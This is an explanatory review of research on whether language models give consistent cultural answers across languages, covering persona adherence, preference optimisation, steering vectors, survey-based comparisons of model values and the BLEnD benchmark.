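# Training language models to give consistent cultural answers across languages, and what it costs in cultural knowledge

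## When an answer should stay the same across languages

The substance of a large language model's answer can change with the language of the question. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) gives the example of a British user who asks an everyday question about literature. Although the model has the information that the user is British, it offers Shakespeare when the question is in English and Cervantes when the same question is in Spanish.

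They call this cross-lingual cultural inconsistency: a model's answers to the same cultural question differ in meaning between languages although the user is the same. In symbols, a model $M$ receives a persona $u$, a question $x$ and a language $l$, and it is inconsistent if there are two languages for which

$$M(u,x,l_1)\neq M(u,x,l_2).$$

The persona is an identity given in the model's input, here usually a nationality. The inequality compares the answers' meanings, so "football" and "fútbol" count as the same answer.

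A model can be right to answer the same question differently in different languages. Someone who asks for the emergency number in Spanish may well need a different number from someone who asks in English. Whether the answer should stay the same depends on whether the correct answer varies by place and on what information the model has about the user.

### Questions with one answer everywhere

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives the example of the share of water in the human body, which does not depend on who asks or in which language. If a model gives different figures in two languages, at least one is wrong, so justifying consistency here requires no theory of culture.

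Models do not reliably give the same answer across languages, because they often fail to retrieve in one language what they learned in another. In *CALM*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, the same commonsense questions in six languages. The model chose the right option 73.1% of the time in English and 49.2% in Japanese. The researchers then trained models to agree across languages, an aim they limited to questions that do not depend on culture.

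*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) extends the demand to the quality of advice, which should not change with the language, since people who use a language the model is weaker in would then make worse decisions. The content can still differ: generic requests for advice drew culturally different answers in different languages, which is a defect only if readers of one language get worse advice.

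It can be hard to tell which questions should have the same answer in every language. Most English speakers would say that pumpkins are orange, without suspecting that the answer depends on the country, but pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Developers who treat pumpkin colour as a universal fact and train the model to agree across languages will teach it the wrong colour for Japan.

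### Local questions from a user of unknown origin

The answer to "What is the emergency number?" depends on the country, which people leave out because a human listener normally shares their surroundings. A model does not, so if it has no other information, the language of the question is the best evidence of where the user is. Somebody who writes in Japanese is probably in Japan. This is the argument for localisation, which means fitting an answer to the culture that the language of the question suggests.

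Requiring the same answer in every language would do harm here, because that answer would have to be one country's, probably the United States'. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions of this type in twelve languages, on topics such as the legal drinking age and the emergency number, without naming a place. In the eleven languages other than English, an average of 50% of responses gave the US answer. Coincidence would account for 26%, since some local answers match the US one (in the paper's data, for instance, Indonesia also has a drinking age of 21). Han and colleagues worry that training that brings languages closer together will make this worse, leaving a model that gives everyone 911 as the emergency number, and they measured the loss of localisation in several such methods.

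Language is still weak evidence of a user's country. French is an official language in 29 countries. A model that answers "911" when asked in Spanish for the emergency number is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain, where the number is 112. Guessing the country from the language predictably fails immigrants, expatriates and tourists.

In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash the same description of a 38-year-old patient in six languages, thirty times in each. The patient had two weeks of headache, with blurred vision and morning nausea. The model rated the severity at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10 in every language, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs and in none of the Hindi or Japanese ones. Wong suggests that the model takes the language as a sign of the country and applies that country's habits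 of care, so that a Hindi speaker in San Francisco gets advice meant for India. The study tested one model with one set of symptoms and had no doctors' judgments for comparison, so it doesn't show which rate is correct.

Wong proposes that developers tell the model the patient's location, or have the system ask if they don't know it. A model can also list several answers. Some models tested by Mor-Lan and colleagues did this, for example by giving the dialling codes of Korea, the United States and Japan to someone who had asked in Korean. Such lists are skewed towards the United States. On average, the models added an unneeded US answer to a correct local one in 17.5% of responses. A confident guess is good enough for the colour of a pumpkin, but for an emergency number, a short list or a clarifying question is much better.

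### Local questions from a user with a stated identity

By stating their nationality, the British user has removed most of the doubt about which culture the answer should reflect. Writing in Spanish is weak evidence of a Spanish background, since people have many reasons to write in a language other than that of their home country. Resck and colleagues therefore describe the switch to Cervantes as a failure of instruction following, because the model lets the language of the prompt override the user's stated nationality. They limit this claim to prompts that include a persona, and accept that adapting to the language is often appropriate when there is none.

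Models often fail to use cultural information they have. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, built conversations in which a user gives hints about their home country, such as the name of a local shop, and then asks for a temperature or distance shown in a picture. With two hints, the models could name the country almost without error, but they chose the units used there much less reliably.

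Stating the patient's location did not make the answers consistent across languages either. Wong added a sentence that placed the patient in the United States, and the rate of emergency-room recommendations rose in all six languages, to 40.0% in English, 46.7% in Japanese and 96.7% in Chinese. (The rise in English was too small to distinguish from chance.) Without the sentence, the rates had ranged from 0% to 30%, so adding it widened the gap between languages. The same symptoms in the same country still led to different advice depending on the language. Resck and colleagues describe the same inconsistency, but with a nationality instead of a location.

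Letting a stated identity decide everything has drawbacks. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models given a user's location worked it into their answers to requests for which place was irrelevant. Veselovsky and colleagues found that adding "I live in [country]" to a request for a short story made the stories more alike and more stereotyped. Miao and colleagues warn that heavy personalisation serves people with two cultures badly.

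*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) raises a sharper objection. It audits three commercial models, varying the language of the prompt separately from a sentence such as "I am from India". Under its scheme, following the stated country regardless of language would count as "sycophancy to stated identity", whereas Resck and colleagues would count it as success. Each view suits a different kind of question. If a user asks what the most popular sport is, the country is part of the question, so using it is not sycophantic. But a model that uses the stated country to decide what advice to give on a personal dilemma assumes a lot about the user, and the charge of sycophancy is reasonable.

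### A Mexican in Seoul

So far nationality, location and language have mostly pointed to one or two countries. Suppose that a Mexican living in Seoul writes to the model in Korean. Miao and colleagues have a formula for the ideal answer that helps to sort this out:

$$P(y\mid X)=\sum_{B}P(y\mid X,B)\,P(B\mid X).$$

Here $X$ is the conversation, $B$ is a possible background of the user, and $y$ is an answer. The model should weight the answer that suits each background by the probability of that background. For the question about water in the body, $P(y\mid X,B)$ is the same for every $B$, so the language should not affect the answer. For an anonymous question about the emergency number, the language shifts $P(B\mid X)$ and should therefore shift the answer. Once the user has stated the relevant fact, nearly all the weight falls on one background, and the language should no longer affect the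 answer.

It can be hard to tell which country is relevant to a question. A Mexican user in Seoul who needs an ambulance should be given 119, the Korean emergency number, not Mexico's 911. If the same user wants a dish for a family holiday, their nationality is probably the better guide. If they ask for a common preschool snack, the answer depends on why they are asking. They would want a Korean snack if they were packing a lunch box for a nursery in Seoul, and a Mexican one if they were writing about their own childhood.

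Now suppose the model is given the user's nationality but no address. If the user writes in Korean, that is evidence that they live in Korea, and a careful assistant would use it when asked for the emergency number. If the same user writes in Spanish, there is less reason to think they live there. Giving a different answer in each language would be defensible, but the answers would count as inconsistent under the definition because the persona has not changed.

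The argument from instruction following avoids this problem in the experiments because of how Resck and colleagues word the persona. Their prompt opens with "You are a person from Mexico", which gives the nationality to the model rather than the user, and then instructs the model to answer by that country's norms and common practices. A model that gives the Korean answer has therefore disobeyed an instruction. A user profile that lists "nationality: Mexican" is a much weaker reason to answer by Mexican norms. The argument holds when the prompt gives an order or states a fact that bears on the question, but it does not show that nationality should override language whenever the two conflict.

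### Consistency, accuracy and persona adherence

Even where an answer should stay the same across languages, accuracy needs to be checked separately from consistency. Resck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a case in which a model scores 60% in each of two languages but fails on entirely different questions in each. Its errors then cover 80% of the questions, so despite the equal scores, the two languages agree only on the 20% that both get right. In the opposite case, a model gives the same wrong answer in both languages to every question, so its consistency is perfect and its accuracy is zero.

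Accuracy also needs an answer key, and many of these questions have none. Resck and colleagues take questions about everyday life, such as the most popular sport in Mexico, and remove every mention of a country or region. The resulting neutral question, "What is the most popular sport?", has no correct answer without a country, which the persona supplies. Persona adherence is the share of answers that match the persona's country. A model can be perfectly consistent and still score badly on it, for example by giving a user from Mexico the US answer in every language.

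| Answers to a user from Mexico | Consistent across languages? | Follows the persona? |
|---|---|---|
| The US answer in every language | Yes | No |
| The Mexican answer in Spanish, other countries' answers elsewhere | No | In Spanish only |
| The Mexican answer in every language | Yes | Yes |

Resck and colleagues call consistency and adherence "orthogonal", which is a little strong. If a question has a single Mexican answer, a model that follows the persona in every language must also be consistent. But a model can be consistent without following the persona, so training for consistency alone rewards the first row of the table as much as the last.

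### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Scoring adherence requires deciding what the Mexican answer is, which treats a country as a culture. Almost everyone in this field does this because countries are easy to name and collect data for. Resck and colleagues themselves call it a "common yet reductive proxy".

Studies that pair a language with a country can choose different countries for the same language. Resck and colleagues and Han and colleagues both draw on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in sixteen countries and regions, but Resck and colleagues pair Spanish with Mexico, while Han and colleagues pair it with Spain. A model that answers a Spanish question with a Mexican custom has therefore localised correctly under the first study's scoring but can fail under the second's. Resck and colleagues also pair Arabic only with Algeria. BLEnD's places are not all countries, since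 it lists Assam, an Indian state, separately. Miao and colleagues chose units of measurement because countries standardise them, but they had to leave the United Kingdom out of the questions on distance and room size because people there mix metric and imperial units.

A user can also belong to a country in more than one way. Veselovsky and colleagues tell the model where the user lives, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* tells it where the user is from, and Resck and colleagues specify a nationality. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, faced this choice when they grouped the people who rate AI output for safety by culture. They prefer country of birth or of longest residence to current residence, since a recent immigrant may have had little time to adapt. They trust nationality less than country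 of birth, partly because paid raters with two nationalities may report the one that earns more. That order makes sense for values, but current residence should come first when the user asks for the emergency number.

Knowing a person's country also explains only a little about them as an individual. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into broad cultural zones and added the zone to a statistical model of safety ratings. On average, the zone accounted for about 5% of the variation between raters. The figure might be higher for everyday customs, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring a person's views from their nationality.

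### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Training a model to give the same answer across languages requires a signal that marks which answer to keep. This is usually a preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two answers, one preferred and one rejected. For the neutral question about sport, asked in Greek, the preferred answer might be "football" and the rejected answer "basketball".

The older way to learn from such pairs first fits a separate reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. It then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores without letting it drift far from the original. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their starting point is that the best possible solution to the older problem has a known form,

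$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of how people choose between two options, only the difference between two rewards matters, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt. It cancels. What is left is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the quantity that training tries to make small:

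$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right),\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs and $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of pairs in it, so the loss is an average over pairs.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
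- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same for the original model, which stays fixed. Their ratio $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of $y$.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss ties the new model to the old one. A small $\beta$ allows large departures.

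Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are one and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose that training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the rejected one. With $\beta=0.1$, the value that Resck and colleagues use, the loss falls only to about 0.626, so it can still fall much further. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, relative to the original model, change the weights most, and a pair's effect shrinks as its margin grows.

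This loss depends only on how the likelihoods of the two answers change relative to each other, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected one drops faster. C-3PO, the method of Resck and colleagues, treats the answer the model gives in the most languages as preferred, and the loss does not check whether that answer is true or suits the user.

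Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so C-3PO uses low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). This method freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, it can cut the number of trainable values by a factor of 10,000.

### Steering vectors

It is also possible to change a model's answers without training it at all. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to these activations while the model runs. Veselovsky and colleagues compute the vector for layer $j$ as a difference between two averages:

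$$v^{(j)}=\mu_+^{(j)}-\mu_-^{(j)},\qquad \mu_\pm^{(j)}=\frac{1}{|D^\pm|}\sum_{x\in D^\pm}h_t^{(j)}(x).$$

$D^+$ is a set of prompts that show the behaviour the researchers want, $D^-$ a matching set that does not, and $h_t^{(j)}(x)$ the activations of layer $j$ at the last token $t$ of prompt $x$. $\mu_+^{(j)}$ and $\mu_-^{(j)}$ are the average activations over the two sets. While the model writes its answer, they replace the activations with

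$$\tilde h_t^{(j)}(x)=h_t^{(j)}(x)+\alpha\,v^{(j)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

The method comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). Its pairs repeat the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, so everything else cancels in the subtraction. Veselovsky and colleagues leave out the answer and instead pair versions of a question, for example with and without a sentence about where the user lives. Resck and colleagues do much the same with and without the persona. The choice of pairs matters because any systematic difference between the two sets ends up in the vector. If one set is in Turkish and the other in English, the vector will encode language as well as culture.

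Panickssery and colleagues found that steering with large multipliers made the model's free text worse, so anyone who steers a model has to search for a multiplier that changes the answer without making the writing worse.

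## Tests of prompt language and stated identity in existing models

Steering and training are worthwhile only if a better prompt would not be enough. Several experiments leave the model unchanged and vary only the language of the prompt, the identity stated in it, or both.

### The explicit–implicit gap

Veselovsky and colleagues asked each question in English and in a local language (Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali), and in each language with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The questions cover names, cities and everyday culture. Each offers one American and one local option, such as two first names, and the model has to choose the likelier one. Because models tend to favour an option for its position, the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results.

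Their explicit–implicit gap compares two of the four cells:

$$\text{gap}=P(y\mid c,q)-P(y'\mid q').$$

Here $q$ is the question in English, $c$ is the sentence that names the country, and $y$ is the local answer. The translated question and answer are $q'$ and $y'$. The first term is the probability of the local answer when an English prompt states the country. The second is its probability when the language of the prompt is the only clue to the country.

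In most of the seven models the gap was above 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 points for Bengali in Aya-8B, a model built to be multilingual. The gap was smaller in larger models. It fell from 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to 22 in the 27-billion version, and from 37 points in the 8-billion version of Meta's Llama to 20 in the 70-billion version.

The gap doesn't only measure whether a model uses language as a clue to the user's country, because the two cells differ in language as well as context. A model with poor Bengali would show a large gap even if it had correctly inferred that the user was in Bangladesh.

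For Gemma 2 9B, the gap looks more like indecision than a preference for American answers. Guessing between the two options would give 50%. Without a stated country, the model chose the local answer 55% of the time for Russia and 62% for Bangladesh, and it chose the American answer to English questions only 60% of the time. Stating that the user lived in the United States raised that last figure to about 90%. The increase should have been much smaller if the model already took English to indicate an American context.

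When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o refused 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. This is defensible, because some of the questions are close to unanswerable without a country.

A small cue is enough to steer a model's answers toward a culture. When the researchers put a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, the gap shrank greatly in every model and language. A whole question in Turkish is surely better evidence of a Turkish user than the name of one Turkish dish, yet it had less effect on the models' answers.

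Short stories become less varied when the prompt states a country, though the size of the effect depends on the model. Across thirty versions of each of 24 stories, similarity in meaning (where 1 means identical) rose in all five models tested, from 0.337 to 0.368 in Gemma 2 9B but only from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o. The stories were also rated as more stereotyped, but by another language model rather than by readers from the countries concerned.

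### Comparisons with survey answers

Veselovsky and colleagues had an answer key, but none exists for questions about values, so researchers compare models' answers with those of people who were asked the same questions. Most use either the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, work and family with large samples in dozens of countries, or Hofstede's Values Survey Module, whose 24 questions measure six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy.

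*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) established cultural prompting, which means telling a model that it is an average person from a given country. When the prompt named no country, the answers of five OpenAI models were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country often brought the models' answers closer to those of people there. All the prompts were in English, so the study could not show how prompt language affects the answers.

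Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested both prompt language and stated identity. They put 63 items from the two surveys to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, in eleven languages, each paired with one country. For each item, they calculated the correlation between a model's answers for the eleven countries and the answers of people there. A correlation of 1 means the differences between countries match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

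| Prompt | Hofstede dimensions | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, stated nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, stated nationality | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing the prompt language shifted the model's answers about as much as changing the stated nationality did, but mostly not toward those of people who speak that language. The differences between the model's answers in Turkish and German had little to do with how Turks differ from Germans. When the prompt stated a nationality, also using the local language made the model's answers match those of people from that country less closely.

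Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, came to a more favourable view of language. They gave eight models 144 questions from the World Values Survey, in eight languages and for ten countries, and asked for the percentage of people who would choose each option. Switching from English to the country's language brought the estimates closer to the real percentages in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The improvements were small, as the average scores for two countries show (1 is a perfect match):

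| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Local language, no persona | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, persona | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Local language, persona | 0.859 | 0.877 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that prompt language steers models better than existing methods do. For these two countries, changing the language works about as well as adding a persona, and combining them works better than either alone. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model they tested, responded much more to the persona. For Germany, switching to German lowered its score slightly, from 0.883 to 0.880, while adding a persona in English raised it to 0.913.

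The two studies disagree about whether the local language helps once the prompt has stated a nationality. This may be partly because estimating percentages for a population is a different task from answering as one of its members. The studies also use different measures. A model can get closer to every country's answers, for instance by giving less extreme estimates, without getting the differences between countries right. Only Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's correlations across countries test whether it gets those differences right.

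### Newer models, and four ways to name a country

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in thirteen combinations of language and country. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B, and the two most recent in these survey comparisons, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt was in the local language and either named no country, said the user was from the country, asked the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

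The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to those of the country's people, compared with asking the same question in English without naming a country. Distances range from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the answers moved farther away.

| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | Answer as if from… | Predict someone from… |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
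| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Language alone changed the answers in all four models, but only Gemini's moved closer to people's on average. Even the best prompts left most of the distance in place. GPT-5.4 started at 0.343 and got down to 0.270 when it had to predict someone's answer. (Some distance is unavoidable, because the method compares a single answer with a population that disagrees among itself.)

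Three of the four models did better when predicting a country's answers than when answering as a person from that country. Those models evidently have more knowledge of a country's opinions than their answers in that role show. Their knowledge is also patchy. Wedgwood and colleagues found large improvements on religion, and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India whose answers are far from the model's usual ones. Trust in institutions was much harder. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated it in India and underestimated it in China.

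### The pull towards American answers

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also compared each set of model answers with the answers of each country's people across all the survey questions. The models' answers were closest overall to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, a group of rich countries whose people also answer much like one another. When the models were asked in Hindi, their answers correlated at 0.25 with those of Indians and at 0.70 with those of Americans. When they were asked in English for an Indian perspective, the correlation was 0.20 with Indians and 0.67 with Germans. "American" is therefore an imprecise label for the models' default values, though a fair one for their default on facts such as emergency numbers.

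In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) asked eight models Hofstede's questions. When the prompt named no country, five models gave answers closest to the United States' scores, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 gave answers closest to Iran's. Cultural prompting, which tells a model to reflect a given country's culture, reduced the total distance from six countries' scores in seven models but increased it by 27% in Llama 3.1. When told to reflect French culture, all eight models gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones, and on average their answers were further from the French scores than when the prompt named no country.

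*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), a second study by the same researchers, tested prompts in English and Chinese, each with a stated American culture, a stated Chinese culture, or none. Unlike most of the designs above, it includes a case where a language other than English conflicts with the stated identity, which is Chinese prompts with a stated American culture. The table gives the distance from each country's scores, summed over six models, so lower is better.

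| Target and prompt | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| China, no culture stated | 1,350 | 1,145 |
| China, Chinese culture stated | 948 | 1,059 |
| United States, no culture stated | 655 | 868 |
| United States, American culture stated | 682 | 855 |

With English prompts, stating a Chinese cultural identity brought the answers 29.8% closer to China. With Chinese prompts, stating an American one brought them only 1.5% closer to the United States, and they remained much further from it than with English prompts. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States under all six prompts, even though they are Chinese.

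The distances are not very reliable. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté point out that Hofstede's published country scores include constants that nobody has reported, which rules out comparing absolute values. Luther and Brown chose constants that centre the models' scores on 50, so a model's distance from China's scores depends partly on which other models and prompts they included. Comparisons within the table are safer than the claim that a model "aligns" with a particular country.

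### Thinking styles and symptoms of depression

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, looked for the effect of language outside opinion surveys. They gave OpenAI's GPT a large set of measures from cultural psychology in English and Chinese. Its answers in Chinese put more weight on relationships with others than on the independent self. They also showed a more holistic style of thought, which attends to context, while its English answers were more analytic. The researchers found the same pattern in ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The pattern fits what psychologists report about people in China and the United States, so in this respect language did move the models in the expected direction.

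Researchers disagree about how general this finding is. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, challenge the study directly. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compares American and Chinese models on similar tasks and finds some of the expected differences reversed. In one task, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 produced more holistic pictures than its Chinese counterpart. This comparison is between models from different countries rather than prompts in different languages, but it gives reason to doubt that these measures detect a stable culture inside a model.

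In *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, Sakai, An and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers with clinical research. That research has found that patients in East Asia and India more often report physical symptoms of depression, such as fatigue, while those in Western countries emphasise emotional ones. The researchers asked five models to choose symptoms for a depressed person from one of six countries. In English, the models reproduced the clinical pattern in 3 of 30 settings. Using Japanese, Chinese or Hindi for the Asian personas improved the match in 15 of the 30, no more than expected by chance. The improvement was statistically significant only in a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o did worse throughout. The models mostly chose the same few symptoms, whatever the country. Four of the five models were small, with seven or eight billion weights, so larger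 ones might do better.

### Letting a program write the prompt

The wording of a cultural prompt is usually one researcher's guess. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) instead searched for the wording automatically using DSPy, a framework that treats a prompt as a program with adjustable parts. In outline, a language model generates instructions, the program scores them by how close the resulting answers are to those of the target country, and the search keeps the instructions that score best.

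The score comes from ten survey questions. A statistical procedure reduces the ten answers to a point on a two-dimensional map of cultures, where one axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. The distance to minimise is

$$d(m,c)=\lVert \mu_{m,c}-\nu_c\rVert_2,$$

where $\mu_{m,c}$ is the position of model $m$ when prompted for country $c$, and $\nu_c$ is the position of the country's people. Eren and colleagues tested five open-weight models, including Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The search beat the handwritten prefix "You are a citizen of…" in most settings, but not all.

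This shows that handwritten prompts leave room for improvement, but it is weak evidence of better cultural understanding. Many different sets of ten answers produce the same point on a two-dimensional map, so a model can match a country's position and still get individual answers wrong. The search also needs survey data for the country, and a prompt tuned to those questions may not help with others. The researchers call for tests on practical tasks such as summarising documents.

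### Too little adaptation and too much

In some of these experiments, models adapt too little to the prompt's language and default to American answers. But Resck and colleagues describe a British user who gets Cervantes as an answer after switching to Spanish, which looks like too much adaptation. A single model can have both problems.

They apply different standards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with no information about the user gives the Spanish answer 20% of the time when prompted in English and 35% when prompted in Spanish. This 15-point effect is far too small for somebody in Madrid. If the user states that they are British, and the model gives the British answer 90% of the time in English but 75% in Spanish, the effect is again 15 points, but it is too large because language should have no influence in this case.

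A model's answers can also change with the prompt language without fitting the local culture for any of those languages, as Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's results and the first column of Wedgwood and colleagues' table show. A stated identity may have less effect in some languages than in others, as it did in Luther and Brown's Chinese prompts. That difference alone can give a user whose nationality is in the prompt different answers in different languages, even if the model never associates the language with a country.

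Most of the study designs cannot separate these explanations. Many pair each language with its own country, so the prompt language and the stated identity suggest the same answer. When the two conflict, the prompt is usually in English. If a model then gives an American answer to a user in Turkey, the cause could be the English prompt or a default toward American answers.

Testing in a third language would distinguish them. Suppose the prompt states that the user is Mexican and asks the question in Korean, with Mexican, Korean and American answers among the options. A Korean answer would suggest that the language has overridden the identity, and an American one that the model has fallen back on its default. The experiment would also need to ask the same questions without stating an identity, to measure the effect of language alone, and to repeat them in a single language. In Rigouts Terryn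 and Bulté's study, only about 87% of the answers to an identical question matched the model's most common one, so some of the disagreement between languages would have appeared within one language too.

### Survey questions and real conversations

When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked GPT-4 how important leisure was in its life without telling it to answer as a human, it sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not important at all", with the explanation that an AI doesn't need leisure. They left prompts without that instruction out of their main analysis. Studies that include them risk mistaking a switch between answering as a person and as an AI for a cultural difference.

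Translation can also create differences. For instance, the German version of the World Values Survey's question about casual sex asks about frequently changing partners, which is more specific than the English. Even human answers are hard to compare across countries, as *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) acknowledges, though it uses the surveys as its ground truth.

In conversation, a model can ask where the user lives or give answers for several countries. Either may be the best response, but a multiple-choice test counts both as invalid. The prompts are also unusually direct, since users rarely tell a model to answer as a Mexican would. Wedgwood and colleagues found that the more natural "I am from…" had less effect than such an instruction in three of their four models and about the same effect in the fourth, Claude. *Prompt and Prejudice* (Rajesh, 2026) tests even weaker cues, such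 as names, which are closer to what real conversations contain.

A model that matches a country's average answers may still serve an individual from that country poorly, since even in a country as religious as Egypt, the user may be an atheist. A numeric answer also doesn't show how the model portrays the person it is answering for. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté saw some of this when models ignored the instruction to give only a number. Asked about an ideal job from a Dutch perspective, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories, and Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade".

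## Measuring agreement across languages

To test whether a model gives the same answer in every language, researchers need the same questions in each language and a measure of agreement that doesn't require an answer key. Resck and colleagues took their questions from the BLEnD benchmark and adapted a statistic used to compare human raters.

### BLEnD

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of everyday life, such as what people eat on their birthdays, which seldom appears in sources like Wikipedia. The benchmark covers sixteen countries and regions and thirteen languages. Native speakers proposed questions, which the researchers turned into 500 templates on food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. Each template has a slot for the country, so the same question can be asked about each one.

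Usually five people from each place then answered every question, giving up to three answers each. On average, about three of the five gave the most common answer. A country's answer can therefore rest on very few people. In one published example, climbing is the top answer for South Korea's most popular indoor sport, with two votes.

BLEnD has 15,000 short-answer questions in English and the local languages, and 37,557 multiple-choice questions in English only. In each multiple-choice question, the correct option is the most common answer from the place the question asks about. The three wrong options are answers from other places, and GPT-4 made up extra ones where there were too few. One item asks for a common snack for preschool children in Assam. The correct option is semolina, and the wrong ones are finger-shaped biscuits (from North Korea's answers), jam sandwiches (Algeria's) and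 toast (Greece's). Other items repeat the question with different wrong options.

Multiple-choice questions are much easier than short-answer questions. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung et al., 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 language-culture pairs for an open competition. On the new data, GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5% on short answers and 92.7% on multiple choice.

They also warn that recent models may have trained on the original data, which has been public since 2024. The top-ranked short-answer team scored at least 93.6% on every part of the original data but averaged 59.5% on the new parts. Its system also looked up answers in a knowledge base, so the leak may be there rather than in the model. Leaked answers are a bigger problem for tests of knowledge than for tests of agreement whose questions don't name a country.

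### The C-3PO test set

Short answers are hard to compare across languages, and BLEnD's multiple-choice questions are only in English, so Resck and colleagues combined the two formats. They took each question's wording in eight languages from the short-answer part and its options from the multiple-choice part. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to make the questions neutral by removing references to countries, and to translate the options.

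Each language stands for one country: English for the United States, Spanish for Mexico, Chinese for China, Arabic for Algeria, Indonesian for Indonesia, Korean for South Korea, Greek for Greece and Persian for Iran. The persona is separate from the question, so the researchers can give the model a Mexican persona and ask in Korean. Most of the studies of existing models don't include this kind of conflict between persona and language.

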